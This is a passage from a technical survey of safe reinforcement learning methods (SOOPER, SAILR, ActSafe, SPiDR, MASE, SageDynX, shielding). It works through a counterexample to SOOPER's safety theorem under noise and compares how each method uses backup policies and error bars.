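An action that passes the test cannot push the total cost of a run over budget unless the outcomes are noisy. When they are, the test can at most guarantee that the total stays within budget on average. Wendl and colleagues state this guarantee as their Theorem 1. If the noise is Gaussian, the dynamics and costs change gradually, the model is calibrated and the safe prior is suitable, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, SOOPER satisfies $J_c \le d$ in every episode, where $J_c$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the budget. The $\delta$ covers only the chance that the error bars miss the true dynamics, while the noise during the runs is averaged over in $J_c$.

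The theorem is false as stated. The test limits the risk of each action without accounting for the risks the agent has already taken, so many small risks can add up to a large one.

### The proof for noisy dynamics

As before, let $V(s)$ be the safe prior's true expected cost from state $s$, and let $B_t = c_{<t}+\gamma^t V(s_t)$ be the expected total cost if the safe prior takes over at step $t$. If the model is calibrated and the action $a_t$ passes the test, then

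$$\mathbb{E}\left[B_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t\right]\;\le\;\Phi_t\;<\;d .$$

The revised proof of August 2026 distinguishes two cases. If the safe prior never takes over, every action has passed the test, and the expected cost so far stays below $d$ at every step. If the safe prior takes over at step $t$, the expected cost of the episode is $\mathbb{E}[B_t]$, which is below $d$ because the action at step $t-1$ passed the test.

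In the second case, the proof averages $B_t$ over all possible noise outcomes at step $t-1$. That would be correct if the agent had fixed the handover time in advance. But SOOPER hands over when an action fails the test, which tends to happen just after noise has moved the car into a bad state. The average of $B_t$ over only the outcomes that lead to a handover can be far above $d$.

Good outcomes do not make up for bad ones, because when a good outcome leaves $B_t$ low, the agent may accept another action that brings the expected total back up to almost $d$. The permanent handover prevents this only after the safe prior has taken over.

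### A counterexample with a perfectly known model

This counterexample does not come from a published source. A robot moves along a line, starting at 0. Each action is a target position between $-10$ and 0, and the next position is the target plus standard normal noise. There is an edge at 2.326, and each step beyond it incurs a cost of 90. When the robot aims for 0, the noise carries it past the edge with probability 1%. The discount factor is 0.99 and the budget is 1. The safe prior always aims for $-10$, where the chance of crossing the edge is practically zero. Rewards are higher near the edge, so the learning policy always proposes 0. The agent knows the dynamics exactly, so there is no uncertainty penalty.

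As long as the robot has not crossed the edge, its cost so far is zero, and the test at step $t$ gives

$$\Phi_t = 0.99^t\times 0.99\times 0.01\times 90 = 0.891\times 0.99^t \;<\; 1 .$$

The action therefore passes at every step until the first crossing. A crossing at step $t$ costs $90\times 0.99^t$, which is over budget, so the safe prior takes over for good. The first crossing happens at step $t$ with probability $0.99^{t-1}\times 0.01$, and the expected total cost is

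$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 0.99^{t-1}\times 0.01\times 90\times 0.99^{t} \;=\; \frac{0.891}{1-0.9801}\;\approx\; 44.8 .$$

This is almost 45 times the budget. (After about step 450, discounting reduces the cost of a crossing so much that the agent can continue afterwards, but this adds at most about 0.01.) The guarantee can also fail in short runs. The expected cost is 0.89 after one step at position 0, 1.76 after two, and 38.8 after a hundred.

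The error in the proof appears at the first step. In the runs where the safe prior takes over at step 1, the robot has just crossed the edge, and the total cost is 89.1. The proof bounds the expected cost of these runs by 0.891, but that is the average over all runs.

The example meets the theorem's conditions except that its cost jumps at the edge, and replacing the jump with a steep ramp changes the numbers only slightly. The example does not depend on the permanent handover, since the cost so far never decreases and a robot that has gone over budget could not pass the test again. The stricter test on the SOOPER project page leaves out the factor $\gamma^t$, but its value is 0.891 at every step, so the action still passes. Without discounting, the expected cost of 500 steps would be 89.4, because the robot would almost certainly cross the edge at some point.

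The counterexample also undermines the claim by Wendl and colleagues, in the abstract of their ICLR paper, that they prove safety throughout learning. It does not show that SOOPER is unsafe in practice. In the example, an uncertainty penalty of just 0.11 would make the first action fail the test. But the penalty shrinks as the agent collects data, while the noise stays the same, so the penalty protects less against accumulated risk as the model improves.

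A random starting position can cause a similar problem even if nothing else is random. Suppose the budget is 1, and the safe prior costs 0 from half the starting positions and 2 from the other half. Its average cost is 1, which is within budget. The safe prior takes over immediately in runs that start from the costly half, so those runs cost 2. In the other runs, the agent can accept actions until the total cost is almost 1, so the average can rise to almost 1.5. The proof avoids this by assuming that the safe prior is within budget from every starting position, but the theorem assumes only that it is within budget on average.

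Vignola and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their algorithm checks the expected cost of a whole policy before the episode starts, and that cost includes the risk at every step.

### Small frequent costs and large rare ones

The test still gives a useful guarantee if no single step can go very badly. Suppose the safe prior is within budget from every starting position, and let $e$ be the most by which $B_{t+1}$ can exceed its expected value, given the state and action at step $t$. When an action passes, the expected value of $B_{t+1}$ is below $d$, so $B_{t+1}$ itself is below $d+e$ whatever the noise does. If the safe prior takes over at that point, the expected total cost is $B_{t+1}$. If it never takes over, the cost so far always stays below $d+e$, since it cannot exceed $B_t$. Either way,

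$$J_c \;\le\; d+e .$$

Suppose that each step in contact with a tyre adds 0.1 to the cost, and that the safe prior can always steer clear within five steps. If an unlucky step can lead to at most five steps of contact, then $e$ is at most 0.5. With a budget of 10, the expected cost is at most 10.5. The designer can keep the expected cost within 10 by running the test with a budget of 9.5, provided the safe prior itself stays within 9.5.

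In the counterexample, $e$ is $89.1-0.891\approx 88.2$, and the bound of 89.2 is useless. The budget can't be lowered by $e$, because it would become negative. The test therefore works much better for costs that come in small amounts, such as wear or energy use, than for rare disasters, which are the usual reason for wanting a safe learning algorithm.

### Limiting each action's added risk

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents an older algorithm, SAILR, which compares each action with what the backup policy would do in the same state. The agent must avoid a set of unsafe states, such as a walking robot lying on the ground, and a run that enters this set cannot leave it. Entering the set has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, so without discounting, the expected total cost equals the probability of failure.

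Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the backup policy, and let $V(s)$ be the expected cost of following the backup policy straight away. The difference is the action's advantage,

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ measures the added cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, so higher values are worse. SAILR lets the agent take the action if $A(s,a)\le\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small threshold. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action, and the agent may try again at the next step.

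SAILR's rule lets the agent act freely in states where failure is nearly certain whatever the agent does, because its actions there hardly add to the risk. A rule that compared $Q(s,a)$ alone with a threshold would reject every action in those states and switch to a backup policy that could not help.

The guarantee follows from an identity called the performance difference lemma. When the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the expected change in $B_t$ is

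$$\mathbb{E}\left[B_{t+1}-B_t\mid s_t,a_t\right] = \gamma^t\left(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]-V(s_t)\right)=\gamma^t A(s_t,a_t).$$

At the start of the run, $B_0$ is the backup policy's expected cost. In the long run, $B_t$ approaches the total cost actually incurred. Adding up the expected changes gives

$$J_c(\pi,f)=J_c(\hat\pi,f)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

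for any policy $\pi$, with $\hat\pi$ as the backup policy. If no action adds more than $\eta$, the sum is at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\eta=0$ the agent is therefore at least as safe, on average, as the backup policy.

In the counterexample, the safe prior has almost no expected cost, so keeping the expected cost within the budget of 1 requires a threshold of $\eta=1\times(1-0.99)=0.01$. SAILR's rule rejects aiming for 0 because that would add 0.891 to the expected cost. It allows the robot to aim for about $-1.37$ throughout the run, with a 0.011% chance of crossing the edge at each step.

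An agent that has to learn $Q$ can use an estimate $\bar Q$. Write $\bar V(s)$ for the average of $\bar Q$ over the backup policy's actions. Wagener and colleagues require that, for every safe state and every action,

$$\bar Q(s,a)+\kappa\;\ge\; c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\bar V(s')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\kappa\ge 0$ measures how far the estimate may fall short. If $\bar Q$ also stays between 0 and $\gamma$, the expected cost is at most

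$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bar V(s_0)\right]+\frac{\min\{\eta+\kappa,\;2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Because the bound divides by $1-\gamma$, $\eta+\kappa$ must be very small. With $\gamma=0.99$, it must be at most 0.0001 to keep the added probability of failure within 1%. If the estimate differs from one with $\kappa=0$ by up to $\varepsilon$, then $\kappa$ can be as large as $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, which adds $199\,\varepsilon$ to the bound. Even with $\eta=0$, an error of 0.00005 would use up almost all of the 1%. Unlike in SOOPER's test without noise, errors at different steps can add up.

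### Charging risk to the budget

The performance difference lemma also supports a more flexible rule than a fixed threshold. The agent keeps an account of the expected cost its decisions have added. The account starts at the safe prior's expected cost, $S_0=J_c(\hat\pi,f)$. The agent may take an action only if

$$S_t+\gamma^t A(s_t,a_t)\le d,$$

and the left-hand side then becomes the new balance $S_{t+1}$. Otherwise the safe prior chooses the action, at no charge. Since the balance never exceeds $d$, and the lemma makes its expected final value equal to $J_c$, the expected cost stays within budget.

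This rule is closer to SOOPER's than it may look. SOOPER's sum can be written as

$$\Phi_t=c_{<t}+\gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t)=B_t+\gamma^t A(s_t,a_t),$$

leaving aside the uncertainty penalty. The only difference is that the account uses $S_t$ where SOOPER uses $B_t$. For a fixed starting position and dynamics without noise, the two are equal and so are the rules. With noise, the difference $B_t-S_t$ is the luck the agent has had so far. SOOPER's test lets the agent spend good luck on new risks, but the account does not.

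The counterexample shows how much they can differ. The second column below is conditional on the robot not having crossed the edge, and the third shows what the balance would be if the agent kept aiming for 0.

| Step | SOOPER's sum | Balance of the account |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 0.882 | 1.773 |
| 2 | 0.873 | 2.646 |

SOOPER's test accepts all three actions. The account accepts the first and rejects the second, so the robot can take one risky step and must then stay further from the edge. Because of the discount, the remaining 0.109 would be enough for another risky step at step 210. The agent could also spread the budget over many smaller risks, as under SAILR's rule.

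An action that is safer than the safe prior's own choice has a negative advantage, so it earns a credit. This is legitimate because the credit depends on the decision, not its outcome. Bad luck doesn't affect the balance either, so an agent with budget left could keep taking risks after an accident with a cost of 90. Requiring an action to pass both rules avoids this without weakening the guarantee, since each additional rejection means that the safe prior chooses the action for that step.

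When the model is uncertain, an estimate of $V(s)$ that is too high makes the action look less costly than it is, because the advantage subtracts $V(s)$. The estimate must therefore lie above the safe prior's true cost and also satisfy the inequality that Wagener and colleagues use, with $\kappa=0$. The exact maximum over the plausible set satisfies this inequality whenever the error bars are valid. SOOPER's penalised estimate does too if the agent caps it at $C/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible total cost, in every update. The account then starts at the average of this estimate over the starting positions.

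Keeping an account makes the agent more cautious. SOOPER's test only reserves budget for the uncertainty penalty, whereas an account permanently deducts any amount by which the penalty exceeds the one already included in the estimate for the safe prior. If every action carried an extra charge of 2, a budget of 10 would allow at most five actions, even if all five went perfectly. With penalties near the proven size, an agent with such an account would almost never depart from the safe prior.

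### Worst-case noise and chance constraints

Another fix is to assume the worst about the noise as well as the dynamics. If the noise is bounded, the agent can calculate the highest total cost that any allowed disturbance could cause. The proof for noise-free dynamics then applies, and the budget holds in every run instead of only on average. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so under the worst possible disturbance even the safe prior would cross the edge, and no action would pass the test.

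The designer can choose a limit that the noise rarely exceeds. With a limit of 5 in the counterexample, the robot must aim below $-2.67$ so that no disturbance within the limit can carry it past the edge. The probability of a larger disturbance in the dangerous direction is about 0.00003% per step. The expected discounted cost is then at most about 0.003, so the robot leaves almost all of its budget of 1 unused in order to be nearly certain of staying safe. This much caution may be reasonable when the cost represents an injury, but it is probably excessive when the cost represents scratched paint.

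A chance constraint limits the probability of failure directly. For a single kind of disaster, Wagener and colleagues rewrite it as a constraint on expected cost. If the counterexample's cost of 90 applies only once, at the first crossing, a budget of 1 limits the discounted probability of crossing the edge to $1/90\approx 1.1\%$. SOOPER's test would still accept the risky action, because each step adds less than 1.1%, and the discounted probability would reach about 50%. A chance constraint therefore does not repair the test by itself. The agent still has to add up the risks, for instance by keeping a running total of the failure probability each action adds.

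The discounted failure probability can also be much lower than the probability of failing during a long run. A robot that aims for $-1.37$ throughout has a discounted failure probability of about 1.1%, but the probability that it crosses the edge at least once in 10,000 steps (less than three minutes at 60 steps a second) is about 67%. Fixing the length of the run and dropping the discount solves this problem too.

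Wendl and colleagues list enforcing high-probability constraints on particular states as an open problem for SOOPER. They mention an earlier algorithm, MASE, that enforces such constraints, but it relies on an emergency stop that works in any state. A car on a flat floor may have something close to such a stop, but a drone in flight does not.

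## Where the safe prior comes from and what it must satisfy

After an action fails the test, the safe prior controls the rest of the run, and SOOPER has no other safeguard behind it. Wendl and colleagues list what they need from this policy in their Assumption 4:

1. From the starting states, its expected total cost is within the budget under every model in the initial plausible set $\mathcal{F}_0$.
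2. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its true expected cost from any state is no higher than that of the best safe policy, meaning the policy with the highest reward among those that keep within the budget.
3. It chooses its actions at random, from a Gaussian distribution cut off at the limits of the action range.

The safety proof uses only the first condition. The other two are used to prove that the agent eventually performs as well as the best safe policy.

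### A condition on every state

The second condition is strong because "any state" includes states the safe prior would never enter, such as the middle of a narrow gap at full speed. The test described earlier can reject a clean drive through the gap because the safe prior would hit a tyre if it took over halfway. If the collision has a safety cost of 3 and the budget is 2, the action fails even with a perfect model, so the agent never learns the fast route. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark. Without the second condition, SOOPER converges only to the best policy among those that the safe prior could safely take over from at every step. A clumsy prior therefore reduces reward without making the agent less safe.

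The condition is also stricter than it needs to be. If taking over in the gap cost 1 instead of 3, the action would pass, even though the prior would still do worse there than the best safe policy. A designer cannot check the condition before learning, because it refers to a policy the agent has yet to find. The designer can be sure it holds only if the prior has the lowest possible cost from every state under the true dynamics, which means solving the safety half of the problem in advance. The usual training methods are not designed to produce such a prior. They maximise reward within the budget, and their objective gives no credit for reducing cost any further.

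The third condition matters because the proof uses the prior's random actions to stand in for those of the best safe policy. The regret bound contains the factor $\exp(D^2/2\sigma_a^2)$, where $D$ is the diameter of the action range and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the prior's actions. For a car with steering and throttle each between $-1$ and $1$, $D^2 = 8$. A standard deviation of 1 gives a factor of 55, but the car would steer almost at random and could hardly keep within a budget. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 raises the factor to more than $10^{173}$.

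Wagener and colleagues require less of the backup policy in SAILR. It only has to be safe on average from the starting states, because the rule compares each action with what the backup would do in the same state. The drawback is in the guarantee about reward. If $P$ is the discounted probability that the rule would override the best policy, the learned policy can fall short by up to $2P/(1-\gamma)$, plus any training error. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward of at most 1 per step, the total reward cannot exceed 100. A $P$ of 10% allows a shortfall of 20, and a $P$ of 50% or more makes the bound useless because the allowed shortfall is at least 100.

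### A simulator with randomised physics

Wendl and colleagues trained the priors for their simulated experiments with a method from *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) for moving policies from a simulator to a real machine. The method builds on domain randomisation, which trains a policy in many copies of a simulator, each with different friction, mass or motor strength, and keeps the average cost over the copies within the budget.

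A policy can do well on average across the copies but badly in some of them, and all the copies can share the same error. As and colleagues give an example of a shared error. A robot chooses once between two actions. Each leads either to a state with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state with neither. In every simulator, the first action leads to the costly state with probability 60% and the second with probability 50%. In reality, the probabilities are 70% and 60%. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a budget of 59.4, the first action just meets the budget in simulation and earns more reward, so training selects it, even though its real cost is 69.3.

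SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost. At each simulated step, it computes the next state in $n$ randomised copies and adds up the variances of the state's coordinates:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_{j}\mathrm{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}),$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is coordinate $j$ of the next state in copy $i$. The rest of the training stays the same. In the three tasks where As and colleagues varied $n$, eight copies were enough to keep the cost within budget.

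They also tested the method on a real racing car (five trials) and a four-legged robot (ten trials). Both machines stayed within budget, although the policies had trained only in simulation. Plain domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines. On the car, it also earned less reward, because its faster policies often overshot the target.

The penalty depends on how much the copies differ from each other, which may say little about how much they differ from reality. If none of them includes a wet patch on the floor, they agree about what happens there, and the prior may drive straight across it. The theorem behind the penalty has the same limitation. It bounds the distance between simulated and real dynamics by

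$$C_1\,\upsilon(s,a)+C_2\,\varepsilon+\sqrt{C_3/n}+C_4/n,$$

where $\upsilon$ is the summed variance and $\varepsilon$ limits how far reality may lie from the randomised simulator as a whole. More copies do not reduce the $\varepsilon$ term, and SPiDR's penalty does not include it. The theorem measures $\varepsilon$ as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if reality can produce next states that the randomised simulator never produces. It also assumes a minimum spread among the predictions, and $C_1$ grows without limit as that minimum approaches zero.

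Randomising more widely does not always help. In a simulated car task, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and plain domain randomisation still exceeded the budget. SPiDR's penalty worked better than one might expect from the theory. In a car task where the training simulator lacked some of the physics of the test environment, SPiDR was the only method compared that stayed within budget. This is probably in part because the penalty makes the car drive more slowly, which helps against many unmodelled errors but would help less against a hazard that is dangerous at any speed.

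The initial plausible set determines whether SOOPER's action test could detect the wet patch. If that set consists of the same simulator plus an assumed maximum error, and the patch causes a larger error, the test will miss the patch just as the prior does. A model refitted to data from the first skid may predict the next one, but a failed test only switches control to the prior, even if the model now predicts that the prior will skid too. A designer could add a check before each run that cancels it if the prior's pessimistic cost from the starting state exceeds the budget. This check would cancel every run if the penalty were the proven size, but with a tuned penalty it could catch a prior that newer data have shown to be unsafe.

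### Recorded data

A prior can also come from a fixed set of recorded data. Wendl and colleagues combine MOPO, an existing method for learning from such data, with a solver for constraints. An ensemble of neural networks learns the dynamics, and the policy trains on runs simulated with the ensemble. At each step, the method lowers the reward and raises the cost in proportion to the ensemble's uncertainty, which discourages the policy from straying from the data. The solver subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and increases the multiple while the policy is over budget.

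Wendl and colleagues trained one prior on 2 million steps from PointGoal1, a simulated task in which a robot drives to a goal past hazard zones and loose vases, and another on 25,000 steps from the real racing car, roughly ten minutes of data. Starting from either prior, SOOPER improved the reward and kept within the budget. But the policy that drove the real car during the recording was the prior from the simulator. The recorded data replaced the simulator in training the new prior, although collecting them safely had already required a safe policy.

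Data from cautious driving contain few collisions, which is a problem when the agent must also learn the cost function, as in these experiments. If every recorded cost is zero, all the networks learn to predict zero, and will probably do so beside the tyres as well. Uncertainty about the next state may still keep the policy away from the tyres, but only if the networks extrapolate differently there. The action test relies on the same kind of ensemble, so it could miss the hazard for the same reason. A Gaussian process would do better, because its error bars for the cost widen away from the data whatever the recorded costs are.

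Recorded data can also be out of date. If someone moves a tyre onto a familiar route after the recording, and the car's state doesn't include the tyres' positions, the model's predictions there will be wrong but have low uncertainty, so neither the penalty nor the test reacts before the first collision.

### Brakes and emergency stops

The simplest prior is a hand-written rule to stop. In one of Wagener and colleagues' experiments, a simulated point robot has to stay inside a region, and the backup policy slows it to a stop. Such a rule needs no training, but the test still depends on predicting whether the robot will stop in time. A car travelling at 3 metres per second needs about 0.57 metres to stop at a friction coefficient of 0.8, and 1.15 metres at 0.4. If the model overestimates the grip, the test lets the car get too close to a tyre. This error is easier to discover than a missing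 obstacle because braking hard anywhere on the same floor reveals it.

However, standing still is not always safe. In PointGoal1, every step inside a hazard zone has a cost of 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a brake that stops the robot inside a zone has a total cost of up to 100, while a policy that drives out within five steps has a total cost of at most 5. The brake then violates SOOPER's second condition. The test would also reject a brief crossing well within the budget, because it allows for the robot having to stop halfway.

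In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) assume that their algorithm, MASE, has as its backup an emergency stop that always returns the system to its starting state, from any state. At each step, MASE allows only actions whose immediate cost is below a threshold even at the upper end of the error bars. If no action qualifies, it triggers the stop and penalises the action that led there. Because the stop always works, MASE never has to predict the cost of the rest of a run, so its safety guarantee needs error bars for the immediate cost but no model of the dynamics.

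The assumption ignores momentum. At 3 metres per second and 60 steps a second, a car moves 5 centimetres per step. One step before it hits a tyre, every command may still have an immediate cost of zero. At the next step every command would cost 1, so MASE triggers the stop, which by assumption puts the car back at the start before it incurs any cost. A real car would already have hit the tyre. MASE's check cannot detect this, even with perfect error bars for the cost.

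Wachi and colleagues consider the stop natural wherever a human can step in, but human help may be too expensive in hazardous places, where the agent would have to learn to get back on its own. In simulation, resetting is easy. MASE never exceeded a safety budget of 20 on two navigation tasks, but the setup makes this easy to achieve. Each step has a safety cost of 0 or 1 and the threshold is the remaining budget, so every action is allowed until less than 1 is left, and then the agent can end the run. MASE's final reward was lower than that of the other methods, which Wachi and colleagues think is because the stops cut exploration short.

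SAILR can also use an outside intervention, such as a kill switch, but only if the agent has some other action that the intervention rule accepts wherever the rule would override it. Otherwise the agent cannot learn to behave safely without the intervention. In a simulated running task, a reset combined with a simple rule about body height prevented every violation during training, but the finished policy was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the rule failed to meet this condition. They also show how to combine several backups by using the lowest cost estimate for each action, so a car could have both a brake and a policy from a simulator as backups.

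### Experiments with different priors

To compare a learned prior with a brake, Wendl and colleagues reduced the goal radius in PointGoal1 from 0.3 to 0.15, which makes the goal a quarter of its former area and much harder to find. They tested four combinations:

| Method | Backup | Policy starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | Prior trained on the large goal | The same prior | Learned fastest |
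| SAILR | Brake | The same prior | Within budget, but slower |
| SOOPER | Prior trained on the large goal | Scratch | Did not converge in 200 episodes |
| SAILR's fallback | Brake | Scratch | Did not converge in 200 episodes |

Wendl and colleagues conclude that a prior should guide exploration as well as keep the agent safe. The first and third rows support this well, since they differ only in where the policy starts. The comparison with the brake is less clear because the first two rows differ in the algorithm as well as the backup, so some of SOOPER's advantage may come from the rest of its design.

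Another experiment, on the more crowded task PointGoal2, used three priors trained for simulators that differed from the test environment by different amounts, with more caution where the difference was larger. The priors started with different rewards, but SOOPER reached near-optimal performance from all three and stayed within the budget. All three were cautious enough to be safe from the start, so the experiment does not test an unsafe prior.

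A test with unexpected disturbances comes closer to that case. Wendl and colleagues took priors trained without disturbances and added random errors of up to 0.25 to every action, where actions range from $-1$ to 1. SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five simulated tasks. They attribute this to priors that were conservative enough to withstand the errors.

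## Testing whole policies or plans instead of single actions

SOOPER tests one action at a time, and its guarantee fails under noise because the agent can keep accepting new risks until one goes wrong. An agent can instead apply a pessimistic bound to a whole policy before the episode, or to a plan for the next second or so. It can also keep testing single actions but predict every state that a recovery from each action might pass through.

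### Checking a policy before the episode

ActSafe, which As and colleagues introduced in 2024, commits to one policy for a whole episode of fixed length $T$. It judges each candidate by its worst-case expected cost over the plausible set,

$$P_n(\pi)=\max_{\tilde f\in\mathcal F_n}J_c(\pi,\tilde f).$$

Before each episode, the agent refits its model and searches for policies with $P_n(\pi)\le d$. It picks the most informative of these in early episodes and the most rewarding in later ones. It then follows that policy for all $T$ steps without further checks.

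If the error bars contain the true dynamics $f$, then $f$ is one of the candidates in the maximum, so $J_c(\pi,f)\le P_n(\pi)\le d$ and the policy is safe. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error bars contain $f$ in all episodes, so the policy in every episode stays within the budget $d$.

This test gives the right answer in the earlier counterexample of the robot beside an edge. Always aiming for 0 has a discounted expected cost of 89.1 over the whole run. The agent therefore rejects that policy before the first step, even though the first step alone would be within the budget of 1. A policy that aims for $-1.37$ has an expected cost of about 0.98 and passes. The agent keeps the same controller throughout a run, so it cannot switch at a bad moment.

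The drawback is that nothing intervenes when a run goes badly. If the car uses up its budget on the first tyre, it continues with the same policy, because the average already included some unlucky runs. It also cannot use what it learns about the floor until the next episode.

For their theorem, As and colleagues define the set of safe policies more elaborately. They start from a set $\mathcal S_0$ of policies known to be safe and add policies that resemble them:

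$$\mathcal S_n=\mathcal S_{n-1}\cup\{\pi : P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d \text{ for some } \pi'\in\mathcal S_{n-1}\}.$$

Here $D(\pi,\pi')$ limits how much more $\pi$ can cost than $\pi'$. If the two policies' actions never differ by more than $\Delta$, then

$$D(\pi,\pi')\le T\left(L_c\,\Delta+T\,C\,\frac{L_f\,\Delta}{\sigma_\omega}\right),$$

where $L_c$ and $L_f$ limit how fast the cost and the next state change with the action, $C$ is the maximum cost per step and $\sigma_\omega$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For $T=100$, $\sigma_\omega=0.1$ and all other constants equal to 1, this comes to $100{,}100\,\Delta$. If a safe policy has a worst-case cost of 8 and the budget is 10, a new policy may differ from it by at most 0.00002 in a steering command that ranges from $-1$ to 1. The set would grow extremely slowly. The agent could not even compute $D$ exactly, because its definition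 averages over real runs of $\pi'$.

In practice, As and colleagues drop $D$ and test each policy directly against the latest error bars. A policy unlike any in $\mathcal S_{n-1}$ can pass this test without belonging to $\mathcal S_n$, although they say that every policy that passes belongs to it. The mistake doesn't affect safety, because the short proof above never uses $\mathcal S_n$. However, if the error bars are wide, the direct test can reject every policy, including the initial safe policies, which $\mathcal S_n$ always contains. The agent would then have to rerun a policy from $\mathcal S_0$ or one that passed in an earlier episode, since that policy's true cost has not changed.

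The experiments use approximations that are less strict than the theorem, so the results are evidence only about those approximations. In the Gaussian process tasks, the optimiser subtracts a large penalty for exceeding the budget, so it returns a plan even if none is safe. It estimates the worst-case cost as the highest among several simulated runs. In the image tasks, ActSafe uses a penalty for uncertainty with a tuned multiplier, much as SOOPER does.

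ActSafe does all its safety computation between episodes, so this computation doesn't limit how fast the car can act. But evaluating each candidate policy takes many simulated episodes, and the policies in the image tasks have 750,000 parameters. The theorem also guarantees a near-optimal reward, but the number of episodes it requires grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length $T$, so doubling $T$ multiplies that number by at least 64.

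A designer may care more about the probability of leaving the safe region than about the average cost. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, run each control policy several times and estimate how likely the system is to be in the safe region at each moment. They use a kernel model to estimate these probabilities, with error bars, for untried policies. A new policy qualifies if the lower error bar for its safety probability stays above $1-\varepsilon$ at every moment, and if the run is likely enough to end where someone can reset the system.

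Their condition limits the probability of a breach at each moment, not over the whole run, so it is weaker than it may sound. Suppose every run leaves the safe region once, at a random time, for a hundredth of its length. The system is then about 99% likely to be safe at any given moment, even though no run is safe from start to finish.

### Plans that must end in a safe region

Engineers often control machines with model predictive control, which plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan and then plans again. A short plan can look safe only because it ends just before a collision. Safe versions therefore require the plan to end in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the car, this region might consist of states in which it is stationary or moving slowly on open floor.

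Koller and colleagues combined this idea with Gaussian process error bars in 2018. According to As and colleagues, the method guarantees safety during learning, but it is expensive to run in real time and offers no guarantee about reward. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* supplies that guarantee with an algorithm called SageDynX, which also works without resets. A plan passes its safety test if, under all plausible dynamics and all noise up to a fixed limit,

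1. every state and command along the way stays within its limits, and
2. the last state lies in the safe region.

Once the car has such a plan, it always has a safe option. After it has carried out part of the plan, the rest still passes, because new data can only remove functions from the plausible set. If the planner finds no new plan, the car follows the old one into the safe region, where the known controller takes over.

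To check a plan, the planner has to work out where the car could be at each step. It starts from the current state, a single point. After one step, the car may be anywhere in a small region around the model's prediction. The size of this region depends on the error bars and the noise. The second step may start anywhere in that region, so the planner has to follow all of those states forward and then add the second step's error.

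Let $e$ be the largest possible error in one step, and suppose that two nearby states are at most $L$ times as far apart after a step as before it. The distance between the real car and its predicted position after $h$ steps is then at most

$$r_h=e\left(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{h-1}\right).$$

With an error of 1 centimetre per step, this gives:

| $L$ | After 10 steps | After 30 steps | After 60 steps (1 second) |
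|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 30 cm | 60 cm |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 1.6 m | 30 m |

If $L$ is above 1, the region soon becomes larger than the room and no long plan can pass. The amount of data that SageDynX's theorem requires also grows exponentially with the planning horizon in this case. Steering corrections reduce $L$, so it is better to plan a sequence of feedback rules than a fixed list of commands. In the earlier example where the safe prior halves its deviation from the middle of the lane at every step, $L$ is 0.5 and the region never extends more than 2 centimetres from the prediction.

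The implementation simulates the plan under a finite number of dynamics functions drawn from the Gaussian process, instead of following whole regions, and considers only simple linear feedback rules. Computing one control sequence for a simulated car took 32 milliseconds on average with a laptop processor and a graphics card. That is fast for this kind of method, but the racing car from the earlier sections takes a new action every 17 milliseconds, so it would have to carry out at least two steps of each plan before replanning. Jagdt and colleagues designed their faster Gaussian process approximation for this type of controller.

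SageDynX compares two plans to determine when the agent should stop exploring. One has the highest reward under the most favourable plausible dynamics, and the other has the highest reward the agent can guarantee while staying safe under all plausible dynamics. If the two rewards are close, the agent stops exploring and uses the guaranteed plan. Otherwise, it looks for a safe plan that passes through a state where the model is still uncertain. It follows that plan until it obtains an informative measurement, then replans from there. If it cannot find such a plan, it returns to the safe region and searches again.

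With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system stays within its limits, exploration ends after a finite number of model updates, and the final plan's reward is close to that of the best safe plan the agent can reach by gradual changes. The safety guarantee is stronger than a budget on average cost, but it requires bounded noise, since no plan could pass the safety test under Gaussian noise. The reward guarantee covers only the planning horizon and assumes that the model is already accurate inside the safe region.

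The paper tests SageDynX on a simulated drone that follows a heart-shaped path and on a simulated car that follows a track. It measures each controller's accumulated distance from a controller that knows the dynamics exactly. Over ten repetitions, this distance was about a tenth as large for SageDynX as for a controller that never learned or for one that explored before pursuing the task. The second comparison depends on the length of the exploration phase, which was 500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car. A shorter phase might have narrowed the gap.

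### A recovery controller as a shield

In a method known as shielding, a program checks each action that a learned policy proposes and replaces it if it looks unsafe. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, bases this check on whether a backup controller could still recover after the action. The designer supplies the backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while the backup is in control. At every step, the shield does the following:

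1. It predicts the next state if the learned policy acts now.
2. It predicts up to $N$ further steps with the backup in control.
3. It draws an ellipsoid around each predicted state, to cover both noise and uncertainty about the dynamics.
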